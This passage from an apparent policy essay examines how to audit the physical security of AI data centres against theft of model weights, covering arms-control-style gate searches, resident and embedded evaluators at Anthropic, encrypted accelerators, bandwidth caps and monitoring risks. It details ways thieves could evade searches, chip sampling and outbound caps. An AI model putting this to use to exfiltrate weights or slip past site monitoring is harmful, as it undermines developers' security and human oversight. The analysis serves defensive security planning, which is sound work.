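The INF Treaty also put inspectors at factory gates. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still allowed to make the SS-25, whose first stage looked similar. The United States stationed up to 30 inspectors there, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. Inspectors checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile and could look inside a limited number of missile canisters each year. The Americans also installed an X-ray machine for railway cars at Votkinsk. In March 1990, missiles left the plant without being X-rayed while the two governments disputed how to use the machine. A contract for a data hall should therefore settle such procedures before monitoring begins.

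Gate monitoring worked for missiles because they are many metres long, but a drive that holds model weights fits in a pocket, so inspectors at a data hall would have to search people as well as vehicles. Searching 90,000 exits a year at a minute each would take 1,500 hours. Someone also has to be at the post between searches, and staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time people. Searches should catch most drives and servers but could easily miss fingernail-sized memory cards, some of which now hold two terabytes.

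Resident assessors may be more useful inside the building, where they can watch a 3 a.m. repair or hear that the guards have stopped checking an alarm. The main risk is that they become friends with the people they assess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long they stay at one site, and a similar limit would be sensible for data centres.

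### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in frontier AI and promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI promised to do the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic announced the first team on 15 October. Its six members come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

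Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic gave METR employee access. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. A physical audit could use the same terms, with custodians' names and patrol times among the protected categories.

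OpenAI had not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. This outside test was useful, but the two were not a resident team.

The evaluators' remit does not appear to include physical security. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes their subject as Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management. METR's reviews from October and early November cover automated research, misaligned behaviour and the monitoring of agents. A developer could therefore have evaluators in its offices every day while nobody independent checks the physical security of its data halls.

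Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that those banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. His company sells security services, but staffing would certainly be a problem for physical checks, since keeping one post permanently staffed takes five people. Anthropic could add two physical assessors to the team without staffing every door. The assessors would also need the operator's permission to enter rented halls.

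### Designs that leave less to audit

Developers can also reduce the number of people, drives and connections that could lead to a theft. This removes some items from the assessor's list but adds others.

| Design | What needs less checking | What the assessor has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Secure inference data centre | Visitors, software changes, network connections | One-way links, special-purpose parts, everything brought in |
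| Weights decrypted only inside the accelerator | Drives, server memory, cables between chips | Accelerators, their firmware and their keys |
| Cap on outbound bandwidth | Fast theft over the network | The device that enforces the cap, and any cable that bypasses it |

**RAND's secure inference data centre.** In August 2026, RAND published an SL5 design for running trained models. It divides the system into isolated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. In a typical diode, one end of an optical fibre has only a light source and the other only a sensor, so no signal can return. For the most critical components, RAND calls for formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a design meets its specification. RAND recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limits make them unsuitable for general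 use.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes similar choices. Its design has fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight limits on what anyone brings in, and users have to accept delays. If the example site worked this way, its 4,000 visitor entries and 900 jobs might fall to a few dozen maintenance days, and an assessor could attend every one.

The assessor would then have to check that each diode points the right way and that no other cable bypasses it. Answers to users' questions still have to leave the site, and an outward diode could carry weights as easily as answers, so the outward link needs a separate limit.

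**Decryption inside the accelerator.** In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted, and only the accelerator can decrypt them. It re-encrypts data before the host server can read it and encrypts data sent to other accelerators, so a technician who steals a drive or taps a cable gets nothing readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers a related approach meant to hide weights from the company that hosts the machines. At the example site, that would make the operator's technicians much less of a risk.

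The readable weights are then inside the chips, so someone has to inspect the chips. The draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards. The developer also has to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to check that the host cannot read their memory, that they can prove their identity and that they reject unsigned code.

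Testing a random sample of chips works well for finding a flaw that the manufacturer built into every chip, provided the test can reveal it. It works less well if someone has tampered with only a few chips. Eleven accelerators can hold the whole example model. If a thief had altered 11 out of 1,000, a random sample of 50 would have only a 43% chance of including at least one of them. Ansari considers it implausible that a state would alter thousands of chips one by one, but someone stealing weights would not need to alter that many.

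This design is not fully available yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that current commercial accelerators do not meet the draft's requirements and that their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. New hardware protections take years to develop, so developers must request them well before buying the chips. Even with these protections, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get the weights out.

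**A cap on outbound bandwidth.** The SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if nobody notices an attempt to copy the weights. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, which would take more than three years to copy out at five kilobits per second. At that rate, the 2.1 TB example model would take 106 years.

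Such a low limit allows only about 150 tokens a second, enough for a handful of users. If 10,000 people used the model at once and each received 50 tokens a second, the site would need to send about two megabytes per second. At that rate, a thief could copy the example model in 12 days. The limit is therefore much better suited to internal research than to a public service.

The assessor tests the cap on outbound data by sending out a dummy file of known size, timing the transfer and checking for other cables leaving the area. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar limit to stop chips at separate sites from training a model together, and think it would need only minor changes to existing technology, which makes it one of the more practical measures here. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so a site with a strict cap should expect thieves to try that instead.

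### When a monitor becomes a way in

Monitoring a site between visits gives more people access to it or to information about it. A live video feed shows when the guards change shifts, a sensor near the servers could contain a hidden transmitter, and a resident assessor is another person who could be bribed. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They recommend techniques that keep data confidential, careful vetting of monitoring devices and limits on what they can do.

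Evaluators can also limit what each staff member knows. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the embedded team because METR's staff may also work with other companies. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work. These rules reduce how much one person could leak, but they do not prevent leaks.

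Arms-control specialists have developed a way to check equipment that does not require either side to trust the other. The inspectors supply several identical devices, and the host, in this case the developer, chooses at random which to take apart and which to install. If one of ten cameras contains a transmitter and the developer dismantles five, it has a 50% chance of finding the transmitter. If all ten contain one, dismantling a single camera is enough, provided the developer recognises the transmitter.

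Physical assessors need much less access than the technicians already in the hall. They can check seals from outside the case, with an escort and without a login or their own device. Two assessors add little risk at a site with 120 authorised people and 4,000 visitor entries a year.

The objection is much stronger against live video, because a state could break into the monitoring company and watch the guards. At SL5, it seems better to use a sealed recorder that sends out only hashes and have the site's own guards watch the live video. At SL3, sending live video to an outside company is probably worth the risk, because a disgruntled technician is a more likely thief than a foreign intelligence service.
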